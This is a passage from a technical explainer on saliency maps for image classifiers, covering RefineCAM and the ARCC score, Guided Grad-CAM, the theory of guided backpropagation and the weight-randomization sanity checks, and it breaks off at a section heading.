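$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

ARCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is low. This protects it against some trivial maps. For example, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels did well on Average Drop but got a low ARCC score, because ROAD depends on how a map ranks the pixels and this map barely ranks them. On FunnyBirds, ARCC did no better than ROAD alone.

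### Testing the RefineCAM results

The main test of RefineCAM used 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Each entry gives a method's average ARCC score at the earliest layer used, followed by its score after RefineCAM. ShapleyCAM is another variant of Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level map.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
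| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

RefineCAM raises 13 of the 20 scores. On ResNet18 it improves Grad-CAM++ a lot and LayerCAM only slightly, probably because LayerCAM's early map was already better. It lowers Guided Grad-CAM's scores on all four networks. Each Guided Grad-CAM map has already been multiplied by a sparse pixel-level map, so multiplying several together may leave little more than scattered dots.

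On Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, multiplying heatmaps from several layers worsens the results of every method except Score-CAM, the only one of the five that doesn't use gradients. The gradient-based maps from some of Swin-Tiny's later layers may miss the object, and one such map is enough to spoil the product.

The standard deviations are mostly about 0.3, larger than any of the gains, but they measure how much the scores vary between pictures. The averages are much less uncertain. With 1,000 pictures, a standard deviation of 0.3 leaves each average uncertain by only about 0.01. The rise from 0.37 to 0.51 is therefore not due to chance, though LayerCAM's rise from 0.28 to 0.29 on VGG11 could easily be. Users can infer little about a single picture from an average gain of 0.14, and RefineCAM may well make many individual maps worse.

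A bigger problem is that all the "before" scores come from an early layer, where these methods are known to work badly. The results include no scores for Grad-CAM or related methods at the last layer, the layer most people use. They show that multiplying an early map by later ones usually improves it, but not that the product is better than an ordinary late map.

ARCC may also be higher for products of maps. Suppose two maps have a coherency of 0.9 and a ROAD score of 0.6, but one has an average brightness of 0.4 and the other 0.05. Their ARCC scores are 0.68 and 0.78, even though they could rank the pixels in the same order. Multiplying maps makes moderate values much smaller, so it tends to raise the ARCC score in this way.

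An experiment by Domeniconi and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. They compared the product of $N$ maps with its $N$th root, the geometric mean. Taking the root makes the map brighter overall but doesn't change how its pixels rank by brightness, so both versions must have the same ROAD score.

| Method | Geometric mean | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.63 |
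| LayerCAM | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Score-CAM | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.12 |

For three of the methods, the product scores 0.04 to 0.06 higher, a gain as large as many of those in the main test. The pixels are in the same order in both versions, so the gain can come only from complexity and coherency, although Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that multiplication filters out noise more effectively.

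The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. LayerCAM scored 0.74 on 100 pictures with the same four networks, but averaged 0.44 in the main test. The difference is far too large to be chance, so some setting must have changed between the experiments, perhaps the layers.

The synthetic shapes could have provided a fairer test of RefineCAM, because their correct answer doesn't depend on ARCC. Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes to compare the scores but reported no RefineCAM results on them. Separate ROAD scores for the maps before and after RefineCAM would also help by showing whether the product ranks the pixels better or is just darker.

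### What a fused map explains

A heatmap explains only the part of the network after its target layer. Maps from different layers therefore explain different parts, so it is unclear what a combined map explains.

Averaging maps from different layers has a reasonable meaning when each map adds up to the same class score, as HiResCAM's maps do in a ReLU network without constant terms. If the score is 10, an early map might assign 9 to an object's edge and 1 to its interior, while a late map assigns 4 and 6. Their average assigns 6.5 and 3.5, which also adds up to 10. It is a compromise between two ways of dividing the same score, although no layer of the network divides it that way. Grad-CAM maps from different layers don't generally have equal totals, so this justification applies only loosely to Combi-CAM and Winsor-CAM.

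Multiplying the two maps gives 36 and 6. These values don't add up to the score or to any other quantity in the network, so they can only be read as a measure of agreement between layers.

Even agreement between the two maps is hard to interpret, because their values at a pixel can differ when both are correct. A late cell over the plain side of a white van may be active because its receptive field includes the van's wheels and outline. The late map correctly marks that cell, and the early map correctly marks the wheels and outline. Upsampling puts the late cell's value on the white paint, where the early map is dark, so multiplying the maps removes it. The product is dark there because the two maps' values describe different things, not because the network made no use of the van.

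Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this by tracing a late cell's value back to earlier cells through the network's own connections. Poly-CAM also divides each late value among finer cells, but it does so according to early activity in the block directly beneath the late cell, so it can't move the value to decisive pixels outside that block.

A fused map can also easily look good even if its fine detail doesn't come from the network. For example, multiplying a late Grad-CAM map by the output of a simple edge detector would give a sharp picture of the edges in the right area, with the class information coming from the late map and the detail from the photograph. Such a map would look convincing and would probably do well on the grid pointing game, which ignores detail within a photograph. It would be a useful baseline for fusion methods, because there is no evidence that a method's fine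 detail comes from the network unless it beats this baseline. None of the studies of Combi-CAM, Winsor-CAM, Poly-CAM and RefineCAM includes this comparison.

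## Guided Grad-CAM: multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap from a convolutional layer by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation follows the class score back to the image and gives every pixel its own value. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the combination together with Grad-CAM to show details, such as a tiger cat's stripes, that a 14 by 14 heatmap is too coarse to capture.

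### Three backward rules for a ReLU

The simplest pixel-level map is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used to visualize classifiers. Software computes this gradient by passing a signal backwards from the score to the image, layer by layer. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented deconvolution, which runs the network's operations in reverse to show what activated a feature map. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two methods into guided backpropagation.

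The three methods differ mainly in what they do at a ReLU. Write $h$ for the number that entered the ReLU on the way forward and $G$ for the signal that arrives from above on the way back. The methods pass down

$$G_{\text{plain}} = [h > 0]\, G, \qquad G_{\text{deconv}} = [G > 0]\, G, \qquad G_{\text{guided}} = [h > 0]\,[G > 0]\, G$$

where a bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and as 0 otherwise. The table applies the rules to four units.

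| Forward input h | Signal from above G | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit is active and lowers the score, so the plain gradient passes on a negative signal, which deconvolution and guided backpropagation both block. The third unit is inactive, so a small change to it has no effect on the score, but deconvolution still passes on its signal. Guided backpropagation keeps only the signal from the first unit, which is active and raises the score.

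Only plain backpropagation computes the true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A pixel's value in a guided map therefore doesn't measure how much the score would change if the pixel changed.

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because they had built a network without max pooling. Deconvolution relies on the recorded position of the maximum in each pooling window, and without those positions it produced no sharp, recognizable images for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation uses the pattern of active ReLUs instead, and its images were equally clear with and without pooling.

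### Why the guided map is sharp but barely depends on the class

A guided backpropagation map needs no upsampling, and most of its pixels are zero. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, explains that a pixel stands out only if a path of active units with positive derivatives connects it to the output. As a result, the map has many more zero pixels than the plain gradient.

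This explains the clean background, but not why the remaining lines look so much like the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. A kernel is active only where its weights at least partly match the patch underneath. Adding up many active kernels with positive weights tends to cancel their differences and leave what they have in common, which is the patch.

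An invented patch of two pixels, with values (1, 0), shows the effect. Four kernels are active on it, and the signals reaching them are exactly opposite for "cat" and "dog".

| Kernel weights | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.5) | +1 | −1 |
| (1, −0.5) | −1 | +1 |
| (1, 0.3) | −1 | +1 |
| (1, −0.3) | +1 | −1 |

The plain gradient adds all four kernels with their signs, which gives (0, 0.4) for "cat" and (0, −0.4) for "dog". These are opposites, and neither resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation adds only the kernels with positive signals, which gives (2, 0.2) for "cat" and (2, −0.2) for "dog". Both resemble the patch and are nearly the same, although the two classes use different kernels.

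Nie and colleagues prove the reconstruction result for networks with random weights and many kernels. Trained networks recover less of the image. Kernels in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges are lost, and later convolutions filter out more. But this filtering hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues report that in VGG-16, the guided maps for different units in the first fully connected layer are almost identical, so it makes little difference to the map which of those units a class relies on.

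They checked this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures by measuring the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes in each picture. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation. The small distance is good evidence that guided maps barely respond to the choice of class. The large distance doesn't show that the plain gradient marks the right objects, since noise that changed with the class would also give a large distance. In another test, a tiny change to a picture of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

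In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend the theory to several related methods, including the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions. They show that dropping negative terms during the backward pass brings the map closer to the input, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two differ only in scale. In the two-pixel example, the cosine for "cat" is 0 with the plain gradient and 0.995 with guided backpropagation.

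Nie and colleagues conclude that a guided map is in principle unrelated to the network's decision, while Zheng and colleagues think it shows the input information the network used to reach the decision, rather than a score for each pixel. Both views are compatible with the trained convolutions determining which lines appear in the map. But information that passes through the convolutions is available to every class, so even if Zheng and colleagues are right, a line in the map isn't evidence for "cat" in particular.

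### Multiplying the two maps

Guided Grad-CAM gets its tie to the class from Grad-CAM:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the chosen class at the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge it to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation.
3. Compute the guided backpropagation map for the same class.
4. Multiply the two maps pixel by pixel.

If $B^c$ is the guided map and $L^c$ the Grad-CAM map, the result at pixel $(x, y)$ is

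$$M^c_{xy} = B^c_{xy} \cdot \mathrm{up}(L^c)_{xy}$$

The Grad-CAM map has to be enlarged before the multiplication because the two maps must have the same size. For a colour picture, the guided backpropagation map has three values per pixel, and the same Grad-CAM value multiplies all three.

Suppose a photograph shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog, and the guided map is the same for both classes.

| Pixel | Guided map | Grad-CAM, cat | Grad-CAM, dog | Product, cat | Product, dog |
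| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stripe on the cat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| plain fur on the cat | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| edge of the dog's ear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| blank wall | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM determines which animal stays visible, and guided backpropagation provides the lines inside it. The stripe is nine times as bright as the plain fur in both products because that ratio comes entirely from the guided map.

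The Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" highlights stripes, pointy ears and eyes, and Selvaraju and colleagues describe the stripes as important for predicting this kind of cat. They may well be, but the guided backpropagation map for "boxer" would probably show the same stripes, which Grad-CAM would then dim. The product shows only that the region with the cat mattered and that the convolutions respond to the stripes. A better test of the stripes' importance would be to paint over them and check whether the network switches to another kind of cat.

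Selvaraju and colleagues also tried deconvolution in place of guided backpropagation. The results were similar, but the deconvolution maps had artifacts and were generally noisier.

### Can people read the maps?

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two user studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 43 workers saw maps for PASCAL VOC photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and chose which of the two each map depicted. The study collected 810 answers per method, nine for each of 90 combinations of picture and class.

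Workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, so workers apparently couldn't tell which class a guided backpropagation map was for. Each map received nine answers, which aren't independent, but a gap of almost 17 points would probably not be chance even if each map counted only once.

Deconvolution alone reached 53.33%. The conference version of the paper gives the same figure, 61.23%, for Guided Grad-CAM and for deconvolution combined with Grad-CAM, but also states that Guided Grad-CAM did best, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.

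In the second study, 54 workers judged which of two networks seemed more reliable, VGG-16 or AlexNet, whose mean average precision on PASCAL was 79.09 and 69.20 respectively. Both networks had classified every picture in the study correctly. Workers saw one map from each network and gave a rating from −2 to +2, where +1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and +2 that it was clearly more reliable. The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation.

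Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Guided Grad-CAM maps help people trust the more accurate network. But guided backpropagation alone produces most of this effect, although its maps barely depend on the prediction. Workers may have preferred the neater maps. AlexNet's first layer has kernels 11 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time, which probably gives rougher lines than VGG-16's small kernels. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't separate the two explanations. Testing a pair in which the less accurate network produces the sharper maps would separate them.

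### Agreement with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness against occlusion. They covered patches of each image, recorded how the score changed, and computed the rank correlation between those changes and each method's map, averaged over 2,510 PASCAL images.

| Method | Class named correctly (%) | Reliability rating of VGG-16 | Rank correlation with occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
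| Guided backpropagation | 44.44 | +1.00 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | not tested | not tested | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23 | +1.27 | 0.261 |

CAM's correlation with occlusion was 0.208. Selvaraju and colleagues take the results as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than earlier methods. But all the correlations are low, and multiplying by the guided map raises Grad-CAM's correlation by only 0.007. Nearly all of Guided Grad-CAM's agreement with occlusion therefore comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map.

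Occlusion also can't test the fine lines well. Covering a patch that contains several stripes gives one number for the whole patch, so the reader can't tell whether the stripes or the fur between them mattered.

The user studies don't test the lines either. In the first one, the correct answer was the class that the map was for, not the evidence that the network had used. Workers would probably do about as well with the edge-detector baseline described earlier for fusion methods. Plain Grad-CAM laid over the photograph would be another useful comparison, because the photograph itself supplies the detail. (Later tests with random weights raised more doubts about the guided lines.)

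Selvaraju and colleagues also tested the maps on a network that writes captions. They used captions that described one region of a picture and compared each map's average brightness inside and outside that region. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest ratio of inside to outside brightness. Multiplication makes this likely whether or not the detail is faithful. If one map is three times as bright inside the region as outside and the other is twice as bright, their product will be about six times as bright, as long as the two maps are uncorrelated within each area.

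### Brain connections and heartbeats

Researchers outside computer vision have chosen Guided Grad-CAM for images in which each pixel has its own meaning. Hu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable multimodal fusion networks reveal mechanisms of brain cognition*, studied people aged 8 to 21 who had done a memory task in a brain scanner. For each person, they measured how strongly the activity of 264 brain regions was connected and arranged the results in a 264 by 264 grid that a convolutional network could treat as an image. A second network received 750 genetic variants. Together, the networks distinguished people who scored in the top 20% on a test of reading, comprehension and mathematics from those in the bottom 20% with about 75% accuracy.

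Hu and colleagues rejected plain Grad-CAM because upsampling makes its maps too coarse to pick out small features. The last feature maps with a spatial layout are 11 by 11, so each cell covers 24 by 24 pixels, or 576 entries in the grid of connections. Coarseness does more harm here than in a photograph, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Neighbouring entries in the grid can involve largely unrelated brain regions, so interpolating between them has no clear anatomical meaning.

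From the finished maps, Hu and colleagues kept the connections that were brighter than 5% of the maximum in more than 70% of people. For the high-scoring group, most of these connections involved three regions at the back of the brain that help recognize objects. They suggest that these regions become active first and that others then process the signals further. The maps can't support that order of events, because each grid summarizes the connections over the whole scan. It's also uncertain how closely the selected connections are tied to test scores, since the choice between entries in the same cell depends mostly on the guided map. Comparing the drop in accuracy from removing the selected connections with the drop from removing others in the same cells would test this.

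*Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies Guided Grad-CAM to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have an extra electrical pathway in the heart, which changes the shape of each beat in the recording. The researchers could compute Guided Grad-CAM only when they fed the recordings to the network as images, because otherwise the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps had different dimensions. They used the absolute values of the product and looked only at recordings that the network had classified correctly.

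Taking absolute values hides whether a stronger signal at a marked point would count for or against the diagnosis. The study cites earlier work on heart recordings where the marked regions matched features that medical experts consider relevant. Such a match is encouraging, but a guided map might mark the area around a steep spike whatever the diagnosis, and a typical sign of the syndrome, a slurred start to the main spike of each beat, lies in that area. Comparing the maps with those of healthy people would show whether the marks are specific to the syndrome.

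## Guided Grad-CAM when the network's weights are randomized

If the fine lines in a Guided Grad-CAM map show what a trained network relies on, they should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed because their maps changed clearly, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps still looked much the same.

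*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized can't explain what the network has learned, but a map that changes can still be wrong.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight randomization test has two forms. In the cascading form, Adebayo and colleagues first randomized the layer that produces the class scores and recomputed each map. They then randomized the layer before it as well, and continued layer by layer towards the input until no trained weights were left. In the independent form, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

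The largest network was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and randomized in 17 steps. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

A second test randomizes the labels instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of those pictures. The networks could do this only by memorizing the pictures, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that depends on a real relation between pictures and labels should differ from the map of a normally trained network. This test is harder to interpret, because a network that memorizes a picture of a digit still has to use the digit's pixels.

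To compare maps, they used three measures, each of which gives 1 for identical maps:

- They computed the Spearman rank correlation of the pixel values, both with and without their signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows.
- The third measure counts the edges in each direction within blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and correlates the counts.

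In a calibration test that compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet pictures with pure noise, all scores were within 0.002 of zero, so even a moderate score means that two maps really resemble each other.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) repeated the cascading test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet pictures. On VGG-16, randomizing the last layer did not change the guided backpropagation map. For one group of methods, including guided backpropagation, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they had randomized some of the convolutions, while for the other methods it was between about 0.4 and 0.8. The results also depend on the measure. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an Inception network fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was random.

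Sixt and colleagues also confirmed an error in the code behind the 2018 results. It kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomized, although they should have changed. The original figures make both methods look less sensitive to randomization than they are. In one of the most striking 2018 examples, an X-ray of a hand, the guided maps from a trained network and a completely random one are nearly indistinguishable. That example needs to be repeated with corrected code before anyone relies on it.

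### Why a random network still draws the picture

The theory by Nie and colleagues, that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, explains why a random network can produce a recognizable map. Suppose a kernel $w$ has random, normally distributed weights with standard deviation $\sigma$. It is active on a patch $y$ of the image only if $w \cdot y > 0$. Averaged over many kernels, with inactive ones counted as zero, the weights come to

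$$\mathbb{E}\left[w \, \mathbb{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\right] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The average of the weights points in the same direction as the patch, because their components in every other direction are as often positive as negative and cancel out. In the plain gradient, the signals passed back from higher layers have both signs, so the component along the patch also cancels and only noise remains.

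A small patch needs relatively few kernels for this. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand kernels are enough to bring the error below 0.1 for a 3 by 3 kernel on a colour image, which has 27 weights. They also tried a random network with 256 kernels, each 7 pixels wide, and found that its guided map of a tabby cat was recognizable while its plain gradient was noise.

Guided backpropagation produced noise on random fully connected networks too, because each unit has to match the whole image instead of a patch. Even with 70,000 units and an image only 64 pixels wide, the result was worse than with a convolutional network of 64 kernels.

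The plain gradient passes the randomization test partly because a random network's gradient is noise, which doesn't resemble the trained network's map.

Other experiments by Nie and colleagues show which weights the guided map depends on. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, the map lost more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, training the fully connected layers too made almost no difference. These three layers contain about 89% of VGG-16's weights and turn the last feature maps into class scores.

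They then kept all the trained weights except those of one layer:

| Randomized layer of VGG-16 | Guided backpropagation map |
| --- | --- |
| first convolution of block 1 | blurry |
| first convolution of block 3 | clean lines, but much of the background is visible |
| first convolution of block 5 | clean lines without the background |

The lines in a Guided Grad-CAM map depend on what the network learned, mostly in its early convolutions. The weights that separate one class from another come later and have little effect on the lines.

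### Why the class signal fades on the way back

A second explanation comes from Sixt and colleagues, who studied methods that pass the class signal backwards through the layers and follow only positive contributions, such as one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In these methods, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction.

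An invented example with two classes and two units per layer shows the effect. The signal for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the signal for "dog" as (0, 1), and every layer multiplies them by

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Layers passed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Cosine between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
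| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After more layers, the product is nearly a multiple of the 2×2 all-ones matrix, which turns any signal $(a, b)$ into $(a + b, a + b)$. The class then affects only the final map's strength, and normalization removes that difference before display.

Negative entries can prevent this. With −1 instead of 1 in the top right corner of $P$, the cat signal becomes (2, 1), then (3, 4), then (2, 11), and the dog signal becomes (−1, 2), then (−4, 3), then (−11, 2). The two signals stay at right angles through any number of layers. Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative contributions are crucial for distinguishing classes. DeepLIFT, the only modified backward method that passed their tests, lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

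The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which multiplies by the ordinary weights, including negative ones, and then discards negative signals. Sixt and colleagues say this leads to a different kind of failure and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory.

A rough calculation suggests that discarding negative signals is enough to make classes converge. Suppose all the layers are wide, fully connected and random. If the cosine between two signals is $c$ before a layer, then after multiplication by the weights and removal of the negative values it is

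$$c' = \frac{\sqrt{1 - c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\, c}{\pi}$$

For two unrelated classes, the cosine similarity between the guided backpropagation signals starts at 0 and rises to 0.32 after the first ReLU, 0.74 after the fifth and 0.92 after all fifteen in VGG-16. The same calculation for the plain gradient gives 0 throughout. The calculation leaves out the match between active kernels and their patches, which makes the two guided maps even more similar.

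Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a late layer with pairs of random vectors and compared the results at earlier layers. For guided backpropagation and nearly all the other modified methods, the cosine similarity between the two results rose to at least 0.99. When they compared each image's maps for the correct class and a random class, SSIM was very close to 1 for these methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the rest.

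### What the product inherits

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map, whose lines barely change when the last layers are randomized, by a Grad-CAM map, which does change. In the cat and dog example from the previous section, suppose that randomizing the last layer moves the Grad-CAM map from the cat to the dog and leaves the guided backpropagation map unchanged. The product then changes from the earlier map for the cat to the earlier map for the dog. Its value goes from 0.72 to 0.09 at the stripe, from 0.08 to 0.01 at the fur, and from 0.09 to 0.72 at the dog's ear, and stays at 0 at the wall.

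The rank correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps is −0.58, so Grad-CAM easily passes the randomization test. The correlation between the two Guided Grad-CAM products is 0.8, although one shows a cat and the other a dog. In both products, the strong lines rank above the fur and the wall because they have higher values in the guided map, so Guided Grad-CAM can fail the test even when Grad-CAM passes.

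The visible region still moves with the Grad-CAM map, so a high similarity score doesn't mean that Guided Grad-CAM ignores the class altogether. Mucsányi and colleagues call Guided Grad-CAM essentially an edge detector, which is a fair description of what happens inside that region but goes too far as a description of the whole method.

The stripe also stays nine times as bright as the fur. The detail that the multiplication was meant to add therefore comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly changes when the class weights are randomized. With a random last layer, the network's answer would be arbitrary, but the heatmap would still show the same stripes.

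Coarse and fine detail also behave differently in a version of LRP that tracks both positive and negative contributions through the fully connected layers but favours positive ones in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16's weights, this method's maps changed, but mostly because whole areas became brighter or darker while the structure inside them stayed the same. Passing the randomization test therefore doesn't show that a sharp map's fine lines depend on the network's weights, since a change in the coarse pattern can be enough to pass.

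Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a photograph by the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and the result looked similar to the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps. They warn that people may accept such edges as an explanation because the edges fall where people expect the evidence to be. They judged the similarity by eye, however, and trained convolutions do filter out some edges that a simple detector would keep.

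### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

The test can also fail a good method if the picture leaves little room for the map to change. An MNIST picture contains only a handwritten digit. The map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network may do so too because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this could explain some of the failures. ImageNet pictures often have the same problem because they show a single object in the middle.

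They propose comparing the maps over several tasks to which the same picture could belong. If $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of picture $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network, the effect of training is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x) \left( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \right)$$

For example, a network could be given an ordinary image of a digit and asked either to name the digit or to decide whether someone has deleted the bottom half of the image. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for the trained and the random network on the first task, but clearly different maps on the second.

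Yona and Greenfeld also built tasks in which they knew the right answer:

- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. A ResNet-18 had to name the one from the first group, such as an espresso, and ignore the one from the second, such as a baboon. It reached about 77% accuracy.

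In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object for the trained network. For a random network and one without the additional training, the maps highlighted both halves of the paired pictures. They conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

These results show that guided maps can depend on the weights, but not that they depend on the class. In the paired pictures, the answer always comes from the first group. If the additional training changed the convolutions, they could learn to suppress baboons and the rest of the second group regardless of the answer. The guided map would then show only the espresso, and it might look the same for "banana". This would fit the finding by Nie and colleagues that trained convolutions determine which lines survive.

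Comparing the same network's maps for two classes that are both in the picture would distinguish between the explanations. The MNIST tasks don't do this either, because they compare two differently trained networks. Averaging over tasks has another weakness, which is that someone checking a particular classifier needs the map to depend on that classifier's weights. Knowing that the map would do so in a network trained for something else is little help.

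### Noise scores well, and some similarity is correct

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One reason is that noise gets an excellent score. When two patches have the same average brightness, SSIM reduces to

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

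where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. For maps with values between 0 and 1, the usual constant is 0.0009. If both variances are 0.04, two unrelated noise patches score 0.01, while two patches with a correlation of 0.5 score 0.51. Lower counts as better in this test, so the noise wins although it says nothing about the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary almost like noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage.

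The other reason is that a correct map should keep some similarity when only the later layers are random. If the trained early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can make the lake matter, so it should stay dark in both maps. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of cells, the activations in one are at least five times as large as those in the other, and each group contributes a randomly weighted sum of its activations. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution has at most about a 6% chance of being as large.

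This also applies to Grad-CAM. At the last layer of a ResNet, random class weights give the largest positive and negative values to cells where many feature maps are strongly active. The ReLU then sets the negative cells to zero. In an image of a cat and a dog against a blank wall, the bright region may move from the cat to the dog, but it is unlikely to move to the wall.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution in the last stage of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The heatmap for the correct class barely changed. This was the correct result, because the network still behaved much as before.

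They also found that guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients in an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). They divided each picture into small regions, blurred the 30 that scored highest in a map, and tracked the fall in the network's confidence. Confidence fell fastest for guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP.

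This is evidence that guided maps tend to mark regions the network needs. But blurring changes a region only if it contains edges or texture, so any map that marks edges has an advantage. ImageNet pictures also tend to have one main object, so using the same map for every class lowers its score only slightly. An edge detector would be the obvious baseline, and photographs containing two classes would be the obvious test images. Like the occlusion test by Selvaraju and colleagues, this test scores whole regions (up to 15 pixels wide) rather than single lines.

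Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should depend on the network's weights. They recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomizing the weights changes the explanation, not to choose between methods that pass.

Even that result can depend on whether the maps use absolute or signed values. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which integrated gradients failed the cascading test with absolute values but passed with signed ones. With absolute values, a pixel that switches from strong evidence for the class to strong evidence against it appears unchanged.

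### Repairs to the test

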